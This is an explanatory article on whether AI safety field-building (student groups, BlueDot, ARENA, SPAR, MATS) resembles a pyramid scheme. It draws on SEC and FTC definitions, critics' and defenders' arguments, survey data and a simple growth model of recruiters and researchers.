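# Does AI Safety Recruiting Mostly Produce More Recruiters? The Pyramid Criticism and Its Replies

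## How people enter AI safety work, and what a pyramid scheme is

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working on these risks full time in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, and credits much of the increase to deliberate recruiting and training. People in the field call this effort field-building. It consists of recruiting newcomers, training them, placing them in jobs and supporting them once they are there. Some critics liken it to a pyramid scheme because, in their view, too many newcomers go on to recruit and train more newcomers. Defenders reply that a young field ought to recruit first.

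### From a student group to a first job

Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run programmes for people entering the field, say that a researcher usually goes through BlueDot, then ARENA, SPAR and MATS, before taking a junior research job and then a senior one. Imagine a computer science student, Ruth, who takes all these steps.

A student might first hear about AI risk in a discussion group run by other students at her university. Kairos supports such groups through its Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives student organizers money, training and a mentor. Much of the money comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. It used to fund the groups directly, then handed that task to Kairos. Its grant notice, *Kairos Project*, records $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship.

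Ruth's first choice is whether to take over the group. If she does, she becomes a recruiter, which from here on means anyone whose main job is to attract, train or place other people, such as student organizers, the staff of training programmes and career advisers. A researcher who mentors someone for a few hours a week is not a recruiter. Kairos and Constellation describe a career path in which a student runs a strong group and then hopes that a field-building organization will hire her, with no steps in between. Kairos does offer one small opening by paying current and former organizers to mentor newer ones.

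Suppose Ruth takes a course from BlueDot Impact instead of organizing. BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and now has a staff of 20. Its courses are free and online, and most take 25 to 30 hours over five days or five weeks. Participants do the reading alone, then discuss it in groups of about eight with a facilitator who knows the subject. The introductory course on AI strategy is open to anyone, while the technical one assumes a basic understanding of how developers train language models. Donors cover the cost. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, lists a single grant to BlueDot of $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot also gives money to people changing careers or starting projects.

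Former students can come back as facilitators. For someone with another job, this takes a few hours a week, so she is still mainly a researcher or student. If she joined BlueDot's staff to run the courses, she would become a recruiter.

To run experiments, Ruth needs engineering skills as well as knowledge of the arguments. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Open Philanthropy has funded this programme too. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces the record of a 2025 grant of about $1.04 million, and Open Philanthropy had earlier given $223,569 to the AI company Conjecture to support ARENA.

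Ruth next does her first supervised research through the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a part-time remote programme that Kairos runs. A mentor, usually a working researcher, proposes a three-month project and picks mentees from the applicants. Ruth works 5 to 20 hours a week, and her mentor 2 to 10. She submits regular written reports, and the round ends with a Demo Day that AI safety organizations attend. Mentors get help with their own research agenda, and some later hire their mentees. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects.

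SPAR also needs people to keep it running. Kairos' *Contractor, Supervised Program for Alignment Research* advertises a part-time remote job coordinating workshops, helping organize the Demo Day and meeting participants one to one. A mentee who found she preferred organizing to research could start there.

At MATS (the letters once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), the work becomes full time. It too began small, as a part-time project of Stanford students, according to 80,000 Hours. MATS is a fellowship, a paid training programme in which each fellow has a mentor. It lasts ten or twelve weeks depending on the cohort, mostly in Berkeley or London. The cohort starting in January 2027 will be offered a $19,200 stipend, computing worth $24,000, and free housing and food. Applicants answer written questions and sit a reasoning test, and those who want to do experimental work are then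 assessed on coding and research judgement. The mentors come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from independent groups such as Redwood Research. They rank the candidates they want, and a matching process combines their rankings with the applicants' own. Fellows can afterwards apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and about three quarters of fellows stay on, according to a MATS guide for applicants (2026). Open Philanthropy has also helped to pay for MATS. Good Ventures' *MATS Research* records $2.3 million for the research projects of one winter cohort.

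Some people skip steps. MATS accepts fellows from mathematics, physics or policy research who have never worked in machine learning, so the sequence is usual but not strictly required. People who want to work in government can instead go through policy fellowships.

MATS is also where the paths divide most. Mentors supply expertise in a research area, while the programme employs research managers, who check in with fellows, get stalled projects moving and give career advice, and community managers, who look after life outside the research. Ruth could apply for either kind of job. A research manager's skills are close to a researcher's, but the main job is helping other people make progress, so a research manager on a training programme's staff counts as a recruiter. Someone who leads a team inside a research organization does not, because the team produces research. Since autumn 2026, fellows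 have also been able to train for organizing from the start, in a track called Founding & Field-Building that MATS (2026) added alongside its research tracks.

Most of Ruth's cohort came for the research jobs. If she gets one at an AI company, a nonprofit or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, she will do direct work, which is research, policy or engineering meant to reduce the risk itself rather than enlarge the workforce. She can still teach. SPAR looks for mentors with the experience of a late-stage PhD student "or a MATS scholar", so a recent MATS fellow may supervise newcomers two steps behind her if the project is close to her existing research. She would still be a researcher by the definition above if she spent an hour or two a day on this.

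The money comes from a handful of philanthropists, and the people being trained don't provide a large share of it at any point on this route. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest based on best guesses and public information, lists the main sources of grants for the whole field, including research. By its figures, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025, and all the other listed funders together gave roughly $150 million. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune derives from Facebook, and the foundation files its field-building grants under "capacity building". The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 are about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million through Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave the field nothing in 2025. If those guesses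 are right, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from over 70% to a little over half.

### What counts as a pyramid scheme

The US securities regulator, the SEC, defines a pyramid scheme as an investment fraud in which new participants' fees typically go to existing participants for recruiting them. Warning signs include a compulsory buy-in, an emphasis on recruiting, a promise of high returns in a short time and no genuine product. The SEC says that every such scheme eventually collapses and that most investors lose their money.

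The collapse follows from the arithmetic. Suppose that one founder recruits two people and that everyone who joins must recruit two more:

- The nth layer of recruits holds 2ⁿ people, and since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, the 33rd layer would need more people than there are on Earth.
- All the layers above it, founder included, hold 2ⁿ − 1 people, so whenever recruitment stops, just over half of the members are in the last layer and have recruited nobody.

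Faster recruitment only makes a pyramid scheme run out of recruits sooner. The SEC's *Pyramid Schemes* (2013) works through an example in which each member recruits six people, which passes the population of the United States at level 11 and the world's population at level 13. In that example, about five in six members are in the bottom layer when the recruits run out.

People often confuse a pyramid scheme with a Ponzi scheme, which also pays old members with new members' money. The SEC's *Ponzi Schemes* traces the name to Charles Ponzi, who in the 1920s promised investors a 50% return within a few months from a supposed trade in international mail coupons, and paid early investors with later investors' money. Investors in a Ponzi scheme hand over money and wait, believing that a real investment is earning the return. In a pyramid scheme, according to *Pyramid Scheme* by the Eastern Caribbean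 securities regulator (ECSRC), participants must pay a fee and find new distributors before they receive anything. They therefore know that they are recruiting, though they may not know how unlikely their recruits are to make money.

American law has a more exact test, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair business practices, set out in *In the Matter of Koscot Interplanetary, Inc., et al* (1975). Koscot, of Orlando, Florida, sold real cosmetics through layers of independent sellers. A "beauty advisor" could start with a $10 kit and sell to the public. Higher up, a distributor paid up to $5,000 for initial stock and the right to recruit others. A distributor who recruited another received $2,650 of the newcomer's $5,000. Ignoring income from cosmetics sales, a distributor therefore needed two recruits at the same level to get the money back, and each of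 those needed two more, which is the doubling worked out above. The FTC argued in its original complaint that the demand for recruits grew "in geometric progression" while the number of possible investors in any one area stayed roughly constant. The judge who first heard the case estimated that the company had taken $44 million from consumers.

The Commission defined such schemes as ones in which participants pay for the right to sell a product and the right to earn, for recruiting other participants, "rewards which are unrelated to sale of the product to ultimate users". Someone who buys lipstick to wear it is an ultimate user, but a distributor who buys a case of it to qualify for a bonus is not.

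The Commissioners objected mainly to the promise that anyone can recover an investment by persuading others to invest, because it cannot come true for people in the bottom layer. They also accepted the argument that once recruiting pays better than selling, the company and its distributors put their effort into recruiting and neglect the shops and customers, until there are far more distributors than the sales can support. On this argument, even a good product can go unsold because nobody has much reason to sell it.

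A genuine product is therefore no defence, although the lack of one is on the SEC's list of warning signs. The FTC's *Business Guidance Concerning Multi-Level Marketing* states that a company can sell high-quality goods to many retail customers and still be a pyramid scheme. No percentage of outside sales makes a company safe. FTC staff look at how the arrangement works in practice: what the marketing and training stress, how participants actually make money, and whether they must recruit to reach the better rewards. The guidance cites BurnLounge, which sold packages of music merchandise together with the chance to earn by recruiting. BurnLounge argued that people wanted the merchandise, but when a court made it offer the packages without the earning opportunity, monthly sales fell by almost 98%.

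Lawful multi-level marketing looks similar from the outside. The company sells through participants who also recruit others, so each has a "downline" of recruits and recruits' recruits. According to an SEC alert to investors, it is lawful because participants earn money from products or services that they and their downline sell to people outside the programme. FTC staff and the industry still disagree about where the line falls. For FTC staff, the decisive question is whether the pay plan gives people an incentive to recruit, or makes large rewards depend on recruiting. Industry prefers to ask whether the rewards come primarily from retail sales. The law firm Kelley Drye notes in *FTC Staff Doubles Down on Rejected Koscot Standard for Pyramiding Claims* that the agency argued its stricter reading in court against Neora and lost.

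Under the FTC's decision in Koscot, paying people to recruit could still be lawful. The final order required the company to tie any recruiting commission to the recruits' later retail sales, so that "headhunters" could not collect a bounty for each person they signed up. In a footnote, the FTC added that Koscot could still pay someone a fixed salary for recruiting.

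## The charge that recruiting feeds on itself

People who compare AI safety recruiting to a pyramid scheme usually mean one of three things, and often all of them at once:

- Too many of the people who enter the field become recruiters, so too few do research or policy work.
- Recruiters and their funders judge success by how many people they bring in, without checking what those people achieve.
- Many recruiters have never done the work themselves and so give newcomers bad advice.

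One of these complaints can be true while another is false. A field could send nine in ten newcomers into research without anyone knowing whether the research helped. It could also be full of recruiters who used to be researchers and give excellent advice.

Much of the criticism comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The movement matters for AI safety because people used to enter the field mainly through it. Newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, who helps run field-building grants at Coefficient Giving.

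### A chain with nothing at the end

Effective altruists had this worry about charity before AI safety had many recruiters. A donor who wants to pay for malaria nets could instead pay the salary of someone who finds volunteer mentors. The mentors advise student groups, the groups bring in new students, and the students later take well-paid jobs and give part of their salaries to buy nets. If her money produces dozens of donors, the plan beats buying the nets herself. At least one donor in the movement has paid for a version of this plan.

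That plan has five steps. Suppose each step has a 70% chance of working and doubles the good done if it works, but the plan achieves nothing if any step fails. All five steps then work with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, in which case the plan does 2⁵ = 32 times as much good as buying nets. On average, it does about 5.4 times as much good as the nets, although it achieves nothing about five times in six. In general, adding a step that succeeds with probability p and multiplies the good by m increases the average good done when mp is greater than 1.

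A long chain is not a mistake in itself, but overestimates of each step's chance of success compound. If each step works only 45% of the time, mp is 0.9 and the plan does about 59% as much good as the nets.

More seriously, the students may learn the wrong lesson. If their group tells them that starting student groups is the best thing anyone can do, they will start more groups, and nobody will buy nets. No multiplier helps then, because there is no direct work to multiply. Critics therefore wanted donors to examine each extra step more sceptically and people in the movement to keep a large stake in direct work, for example by giving half their donations to it. They also argued that good direct work attracts people without much marketing. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors, credited much of its growth to the quality of its research.

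Defenders replied that indirect work is normal. Most people once grew food, and far fewer need to now because others work on improving farming. Defenders also thought that people naturally prefer work with visible results, so a movement left to itself would recruit too little. Critics answered, though neither side had figures, that effective altruists seemed to be an exception and were more excited about recruiting than about the charities it was supposed to help.

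### Trust and money as measures of success

*Effective altruism is self-recommending* (2017), by former GiveWell employee Ben Hoffman, begins with a three-year-old whose parents gave her stickers on a chart for good behaviour. One morning she covered the chart with stickers herself and seemed to expect praise. Hoffman thought effective altruist organizations had begun to do something similar. His essay is mostly about funders and charity evaluators, but people often raise the same worry about recruiters.

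He applies the idea of a Ponzi scheme, in which new investors' money is presented as profit, to credit for achievement. An organization promises great results, and people trust it with money and attention. It then treats their trust as a track record and uses that record to ask for more. Nobody has to lie. As long as no one checks the results, the organization can keep growing whether or not it does any good.

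GiveWell was Hoffman's main example, though he considered it unusually careful. It judged charities by what they achieved per dollar but judged itself by visits to its website and the money donors gave on its advice. That total still included more than $2 million for VillageReach, which had worked on immunization in Mozambique. GiveWell no longer recommended VillageReach and told Hoffman it had found reasons to doubt its original conclusion about the charity's pilot programme. He thought the VillageReach money should now count as a cost.

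Meanwhile GiveWell's leaders had taken on more responsibility. They built Open Philanthropy, which funded projects whose results were much harder to check. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in a deal that put its own director on OpenAI's board. Hoffman argued that at each stage they relied on the trust they had gained at the stage before. He wanted funders to audit finished projects before expanding, and each organization to keep to a narrow purpose and ask for trust separately.

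Some readers answered that GiveWell published its reasoning, so donors could judge its decisions without waiting for the outcomes. Hoffman replied that making an audit easy is different from doing one. He had also complained that GiveWell never closely analysed malaria rates in places where one of its recommended charities handed out bed nets. A commenter pointed out that randomized trials had already shown that nets work, and that malaria rates change for so many other reasons that later figures could not overturn those results. Hoffman thought an effect big enough to appear in trials should usually appear in mass distributions too, and that someone should at least calculate whether noise could hide it.

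The commenter had a fairly good answer for nets, but AI safety has no equivalent, because nobody can run a trial that measures how a reading group changes the risk of a catastrophe. Hoffman's complaint therefore fits AI safety recruiting better than it fits the charity evaluator he was writing about.

Supporters of recruiting still usually cite evidence about people. 80,000 Hours describes the field's progress in terms of its growing workforce, and *Building the field of AI safety* argues that the field needs more people of every kind because the AI industry's money and staff are growing faster than the safety field's. Bergal relies partly on a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. 60% of respondents named a programme or organization that her team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. She warns that her team found some respondents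 through such organizations, and that knowing who was asking may have affected the answers.

Even without those problems, the survey would measure influence on careers, not what those careers achieved. The respondents also included staff of field-building organizations, so a programme that turned a student into a recruiter could score as well as one that produced a researcher.

It is also hard to know how much a programme influenced someone's career. *We need more discussion and clarity on how university groups* warns that effective altruists may overestimate how much student groups change career plans. Students who would have entered the field anyway still count towards the total.

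Recruiters also object to headcounts because they miss most of the job. In *Running a professional engine on hobbyist fuel*, a community builder describes how someone might attend one event, get more involved, make friends who ask the same questions and eventually decide to do something. Recruiters mostly work in the middle of that process. The community builder spent far more than the recommended three hours on a report, trying to explain these slow changes to whoever read it. The objection to attendance figures is fair, but it doesn't answer Hoffman, who wanted to know what came of the decision at the end of the process.

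Hoffman also objected that effective altruists attracted people with arguments about global poverty while many leaders privately cared more about AI. Similar complaints about marketing continue. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026), a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism argues that the Centre's brand strategy builds a positive story about the movement at the expense of an accurate one.

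### Recruiters per research job

When university organizers considered turning their effective altruism groups into AI safety groups, one objection was that a student community was the wrong model. An effective altruism group can discuss many causes and careers, but an AI safety group might have almost nothing to offer its members after graduation, since fewer than 1% of them would get jobs in the field, by one critic's estimate.

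At the time, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical AI safety research, had about 100 applicants for each technical research job, most of whom were not qualified. The critic conceded that AI safety might be important enough to justify 10 or even 100 recruiters for each engineering opening, but could not see how so many non-technical recruiters would fix a shortage of qualified people.

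The critic proposed recruiting for particular jobs instead. A few specialized programmes would find and train promising people, and one online course would serve many universities so that students at each one did not have to run their own. The field has largely built this. The course the critic had in mind, AGI Safety Fundamentals, came from the Cambridge effort that became BlueDot. But student groups remain, and Kairos still pays their organizers.

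Others doubted that the 100-to-1 figure meant much, because the job adverts listed hardly any firm requirements and so attracted many unsuitable applicants. An Anthropic engineer had given a clearer standard, the ability to write a substantial addition to a major machine-learning library. A student group might help a fair number of people reach it. General AI clubs also do well at universities, even though good AI jobs are hard to get. One organizer mentioned that Georgia Tech's year-old group already had more than 35 people in its AI safety course, which is encouraging but again only a count of participants.

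The right ratio of recruiters to openings also depends on what the recruiters do. One person who writes an online course may serve thousands of students, while a research manager at MATS works closely with a few fellows. Ten recruiters for each opening would be absurd if they all wrote online courses, but might be reasonable if they were research managers.

*Community builders spend too much time community building* offers an explanation for why recruiters would multiply. A grantmaker at a fund that supports effective altruist groups wrote it before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022. It argues that the most promising students tend to get the most involved, and the most involved become organizers, who then spend their time on publicity, logistics and introductory courses. New members copy what the organizers do, learn little about the problems themselves and don't try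 other kinds of work, so they drift into organizing as a career.

The grantmaker estimated that over 60% of organizers spent more than 70–80% of their time for the group on marketing. This estimate came from informal conversations in which organizers did calculations that took about five minutes. The definition of marketing also included running a discussion course, which doesn't fit the label well if the participants are learning something. The estimate is therefore weak evidence for the explanation, although the explanation could still be right.

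Several readers recognized the pattern. One had the impression that the movement's marketers "primarily activate and recruit other EA marketers". Another imagined two otherwise identical groups, one whose website showed members' research and internships and one whose members had only organized, and expected the second to get worse with every intake. A third suspected that funders asked how many highly engaged members a group had produced, which would give organizers a reason to look for people who will recruit others.

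Organizers can also feel this pressure without a funder. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former president of a university group describes hosting a retreat for newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, NYU and the University of Pennsylvania. The retreat went well socially, but none of the participants were convinced. The president felt like a failure despite knowing that persuading them was not supposed to be the goal.

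Fast growth may also change who joins. Some students accept the arguments quickly, while others raise objections and leave if the organizer has no good reply. An organizer with a target to meet will find the first kind much easier to recruit. The methods that are easiest to copy also spread fastest, often through organizers who have been in the movement for only a few months. If many of the students who would have made good researchers leave, the group loses more than its membership figures show.

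Commenters on *Community builders spend too much time community building* raised good objections. A new group that does no publicity may fold, and one commenter regretted letting a university group lapse so they could study. Another argued that a few students who are good at outreach might do more good that way than in their later jobs, and proposed that two or three people concentrate on outreach while everyone else prepared for direct work. One biosecurity group closed because its core members had learned enough to leave for direct work, which is the opposite of what the pyramid comparison predicts.

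Student organizers can go on to do research or to train others. Bergal describes Gabriel Wu, who directed Harvard's AI safety group and now works on alignment at OpenAI, and Ryan Kidd, who helped run a student group during a physics PhD and now directs MATS. She chose these examples to make her case, so they don't show which path is more common. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that training programmes still have lower status than the research organizations they helped to build. If so, prestige, at least, should be drawing people away from recruiting.

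### Recruiters who have never done research

The basic case for recruiting is that bringing in two people like yourself at least doubles your impact. Some people in the field call this the pyramid scheme argument, because if everyone reasons this way, nobody does any research. A 2026 version of the criticism mentions this problem but focuses on another, that many recruiters have never tried research.

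Some research skills are hard to learn from a course, such as knowing when to abandon an idea or how to keep going for a year on work that one can't yet explain to anyone. A recruiter who has never had to do these things may give bad advice. The newcomer then loses a year, while the recruiter loses very little and may never find out, which makes such mistakes hard to correct. On this view, recruiters should first spend perhaps six months doing research, and anyone who wants to help others found organizations should found one first.

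The critics' other reason is that AI safety is unsettled. In a mature science, people broadly agree on the important questions, so it makes sense to train more people in the standard methods. If AI safety has not reached that point, a standard sequence of courses may send everyone in the same wrong direction. A recruiter who cannot judge research has to leave the choice of direction to mentors, many of whom work for AI companies that have their own reasons to favor certain research.

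A result by the social scientist Scott Page, the diversity prediction theorem, shows why sameness could be costly. If a group's members make guesses s₁, s₂ and so on, with average c, and the truth is θ, then

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)².

The group's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their guesses. Suppose the truth is 10. If two people both guess 14, their average is 14, so the group is wrong by 4. If one guesses 14 and the other 6, each is still wrong by 4, but their average is 10, so the group is right.

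The theorem is sound, but it shows that the more varied group does better only if its members are as accurate on average as the other group's. Newcomers who explore strange ideas without much supervision will disagree more, but they may also make larger errors. Whether the added variety makes up for those errors depends on how much accuracy is lost, which nobody has measured.

Several experienced people agree that recruiters should know the work. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* recommends spending some time in the field before founding a project, including a field-building one, because founders constantly have to make judgements without a mentor. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Bergal that there was too little field-building and that researchers should spend more of their time on it. So someone can accept this complaint and still want much more recruiting.

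A stricter proposal is that community builders should spend at least 20% of their time on the details of direct work. One funder of such work replied that safety researchers had been asking for the same kind of recruit for years: someone very bright and hardworking who understands the goal and excels at something like mathematics or computer science. Knowing the differences between research agendas rarely changed the funder's decisions. The proposal would also leave less time for people's main projects. An experienced manager estimated that staff in a larger team have only 30–60% of their week free for their main project, so giving up 20% of the week would use between a third and two thirds of that time.

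Students started MATS, which counts against the view that only established researchers should recruit. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal that any rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days had turned out badly wrong. Fellows at MATS and SPAR also get their research guidance from mentors who do research. A recruiter's inexperience should matter more in introductory courses, student groups and career advice, where a newcomer may not meet a researcher.

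### Comparing the field with a pyramid scheme

| Feature | Pyramid scheme | AI safety recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Participants pay to join | BlueDot's courses are free, and MATS pays its fellows |
| Source of the money | Later participants | Mostly a few philanthropists |
| Recruiter's reward | A payment for each recruit | Usually a salary or grant |
| Need to recruit | Participants must recruit to get their money back | A student can become a researcher without recruiting anyone |
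| Product | Missing, or less important than recruiting | Research and policy work of disputed value |
| When growth stops | Most participants lose money | Some entrants have prepared for jobs they cannot get |

AI safety recruiting is not literally a pyramid scheme, since entrants pay no fee to join and growth does not depend on new members paying earlier ones. Recruiting depends on donors, and if they lost interest it would shrink however many students wanted to join.

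Entrants do risk their time and their career plans. A programmer who spends two years on courses and applications gives up salary and experience, and may still not get a safety job. One reader of Bergal had met dozens of people in fields such as public health who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills. Another knew two doctors with public health backgrounds who had switched to AI and were doing exceptional work. Whether or not the switch works out, the recruiter does not receive what the recruit gives up, whereas Koscot's recruiters kept part of each newcomer's fee and so gained directly from a bad investment.

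Recruiters in AI safety have a weaker incentive of the same sort if they need good numbers to renew a grant. The FTC's test, whether the rewards for recruiting depend on real sales, is useful here. In AI safety, the closest equivalent to a sale would be research or policy that makes AI less dangerous, and recruiters usually get paid whether or not their recruits produce any. University lecturers are also paid regardless of what their students go on to produce, and that doesn't make a physics department a pyramid scheme. The comparison becomes worrying only if recruits mostly go on to recruit.

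One way to test the pyramid comparison is to imagine that every recruiting job disappeared, much as BurnLounge once had to operate without its recruiting rewards. MATS would probably still fill its places, since most fellows come to do research. A student group that only recruited members would have no reason to exist. The comparison therefore fits some parts of the field much better than others.

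People also disagree about what the final product is. One commenter on Bergal's post argued that people in AI safety have most of their impact by helping others understand what is happening with AI and what might be done about it, and very little through research. If so, a recruiter who explains the risks well is already producing some of the final product, and having many recruiters is less of a problem.

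Another commenter suggested that earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk had led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for those companies must also credit it for the wider effort to prevent catastrophes, and that without the movement the world would be facing similar dangers with less preparation. If the commenter is right, this charge is more serious than the pyramid one, because recruiting that speeds up dangerous technology is worse than recruiting that produces nothing of value.

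### What evidence each complaint needs

The strongest complaint is that recruiters measure success by headcount. The main arguments for recruiting rely on the number of people in the field and on surveys of what influenced them, and those figures would be much the same if the recruits' work were useless. This does not prove that the work is useless. Recruiters are also not unusually evasive, since research organizations have trouble showing that they reduce AI risk too.

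A programme could measure its success better by writing down in advance what it expects its graduates to produce, then comparing them a few years later with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Independent judges could check whether other researchers use each group's results, whether companies adopt its methods and whether governments act on its proposals. If the graduates did no better than those applicants, a large alumni network would be poor evidence of success.

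The complaint that there are too many recruiters is plausible but unproved. Testing it requires knowing what fraction of new entrants become recruiters. A single survey is not enough, because a student organizer may be a researcher three years later and a new field may need many recruiters for a while. If the critics' explanation is right, this fraction should stay high in later cohorts even as the field grows. It also matters what the recruiters would have done otherwise. If someone who would have been a poor researcher becomes a good organizer, the field has lost little research.

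The complaint about inexperienced recruiters rests mostly on argument and personal stories. Career-advice programmes could test it fairly cheaply by randomly assigning newcomers to advisers with or without research experience. They could then compare how many in each group end up in suitable work and, just as important, how many find out early that research is not for them.

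## The defence that a young field should recruit first

Critics think something has gone wrong when newcomers become recruiters. Defenders reply that a young field should work this way for a while, because someone who brings in ten researchers adds more research than she could have done alone. The strength of this reply depends mostly on how quickly recruiters multiply and how much time the field has before its research must be ready.

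### One month for a whole career

Bergal's post, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, starts from the multiplier argument. Suppose Ruth, by now a working researcher, can spend a spare month either on her research or on persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for the rest of the friend's career. If the friend would otherwise have done something unrelated, persuading them gives the field a whole career's work in exchange for a month of Ruth's, which almost doubles her lifetime contribution.

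Bergal calls this the naive case and says it needs two premises. One is about the work Ruth gives up, since a month matters more if she was about to finish something nobody else could do. The other is about persuasion, since her month will probably produce nothing if people as able as Ruth rarely change their plans.

The argument is harder to make when recruiting is a job. A full-time recruiter gives up her own research career, so she has to add more than the equivalent of that career to the field. Imagine that she advises 30 people who enter the field, that one in ten of them would have stayed out without her, and that these three are on average half as good at research as she is. She has added 30 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5 careers, which is more than the one she gave up. If she changed the plans of only one in twenty, she has added 0.75 and should have stayed in research.

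80,000 Hours does a similar calculation for BlueDot. Nearly 1,000 of its former students now have full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot deserves credit for roughly 100 careers, or 14 for each of the seven team members 80,000 Hours counts. With BlueDot's present staff of 20, it would be five each.

The 10% is an assumption, and the staff count leaves out the facilitators who lead the discussions. The 1,000 is also odd, because 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at just over a thousand people in 2025. Either the two counts define the field differently or a very large part of it has taken a BlueDot course. If it has, many of the same people also passed through a student group, SPAR or MATS, and each programme could claim its own share of them. The estimate could be several times too high and BlueDot's staff would still have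 contributed more by recruiting than by doing research, provided that their recruits are about as good as they are.

Bergal also makes a bolder claim about the marginal hires at organizations such as Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams, meaning the people a team would go without if it were slightly smaller. She thinks many of them could found a field-building organization or help set its strategy as an early employee, and would do more good there. She admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work, so the first premise of the multiplier argument rests on her judgement, which she formed while making both kinds of grant. In 2021 she divided her time between technical safety research and field-building, then moved to field-building full time because she thought the field-building team was achieving several times as much. She adds that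 the opportunities in technical research have improved since then.

Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so she has seen many projects and has some reason to think well of them. She asked several people outside field-building for their opinions. Shlegeris did not know how many of those marginal hires could do what she had in mind, but thought that anyone who could should strongly consider it. Shlegeris also described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done, and found it very unclear which had worked better. Shlegeris heads Redwood, so this is a real concession to the recruiters, though it falls short of Bergal's claim.

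Greenblatt also wants more field-building, but would have researchers do more of it alongside their research, because the two kinds of work help each other. Bergal's proposal would take people out of research, while Greenblatt's would not require any more full-time recruiters.

80,000 Hours endorses Bergal's claim about marginal hires, but it quotes her for it and thanks her for comments on the draft, so its endorsement should not count as independent support. A commenter on her post added that donors connected with Anthropic may soon give the field much more money, and that the field will then be short of good people and projects. Programmes take time to set up, so the commenter wanted to start them before the money arrived.

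### What the survey can support

Bergal's evidence is mostly about the second premise, that recruiters can change what able people do. Her team surveyed people in and around the field in 2020 and again in 2023. The 2023 survey asked its 329 respondents to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers, and "my partner" or plain curiosity would have been acceptable answers. As well as the 60% who named a programme or organization that her team funded, the survey gives figures for particular influences:

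| Influence | Respondents naming it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

Bergal's warnings about who was surveyed and who ran the survey apply to these figures too. The answers also mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new, so they are better evidence about the student groups of that period than about the fellowships of 2026.

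If the four influences on a career deserve equal credit, the university groups account for 82 ÷ 4, or about 20, of the 329 careers, which is 6% rather than 25%. That may understate the groups' effect, because a career can need every one of its influences. But the survey also started with people who were already in the field or close to it, so it didn't count the students who went to the same groups and then chose other careers. A funder would need that number to judge how much recruiting a dollar buys.

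The survey counts recruiters as successes, which remains its worst problem as evidence about the pyramid criticism. A field made up entirely of people who had recruited one another could therefore score 100%.

The survey and the nine careers that Bergal profiles do support the claim that deliberate recruiting sometimes changes lives. She thinks this happens because people who have only read about AI risk start to take a career in it seriously once they meet others at the same stage or talk to a professional one to one. She also thinks that programmes and events can work without being exceptional, whereas most people who write or make videos should expect a small audience. If she is right, a fairly wide range of people could recruit successfully by running events.

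### A model of recruiters and researchers

A small model makes the disagreement easier to see. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let R be the number of recruiters and S the number of researchers, a label that here covers everyone in direct work. Each recruiter brings in m people a year. A share f of them become recruiters, and the rest become researchers:

dR/dt = mfR

dS/dt = m(1 − f)R

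If the field starts with R₀ recruiters and no researchers, then after t years

R = R₀e^(mft)

S = R₀ × (1 − f)/f × (e^(mft) − 1)

When f is zero, the number of recruiters never changes and S is mR₀t. The table starts with 10 recruiters, who each bring in two people a year.

| Recruiter share f | Researchers, year 2 | Recruiters, year 2 | Researchers, year 5 | Recruiters, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
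| 0 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 15 | 155 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 74 | 1,474 | 1,484 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 366 | 9,002 | 81,031 |

After two years, a field that turns nine in ten newcomers into recruiters has 366 recruiters but no more researchers than a field that turns none of them into recruiters. A critic who looked at it then would see everything the pyramid comparison predicts. After five years, the field that recruits has 90 times as many researchers as the other.

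The critic would still have a point in year five, because there are nine recruiters for every researcher. Over time, S/R approaches (1 − f)/f, which doesn't depend on m, so better recruiters make both groups grow faster without changing the long-run ratio. Defenders tend to argue about S, the number of researchers, while critics argue about S/R, so both can be right about the same field.

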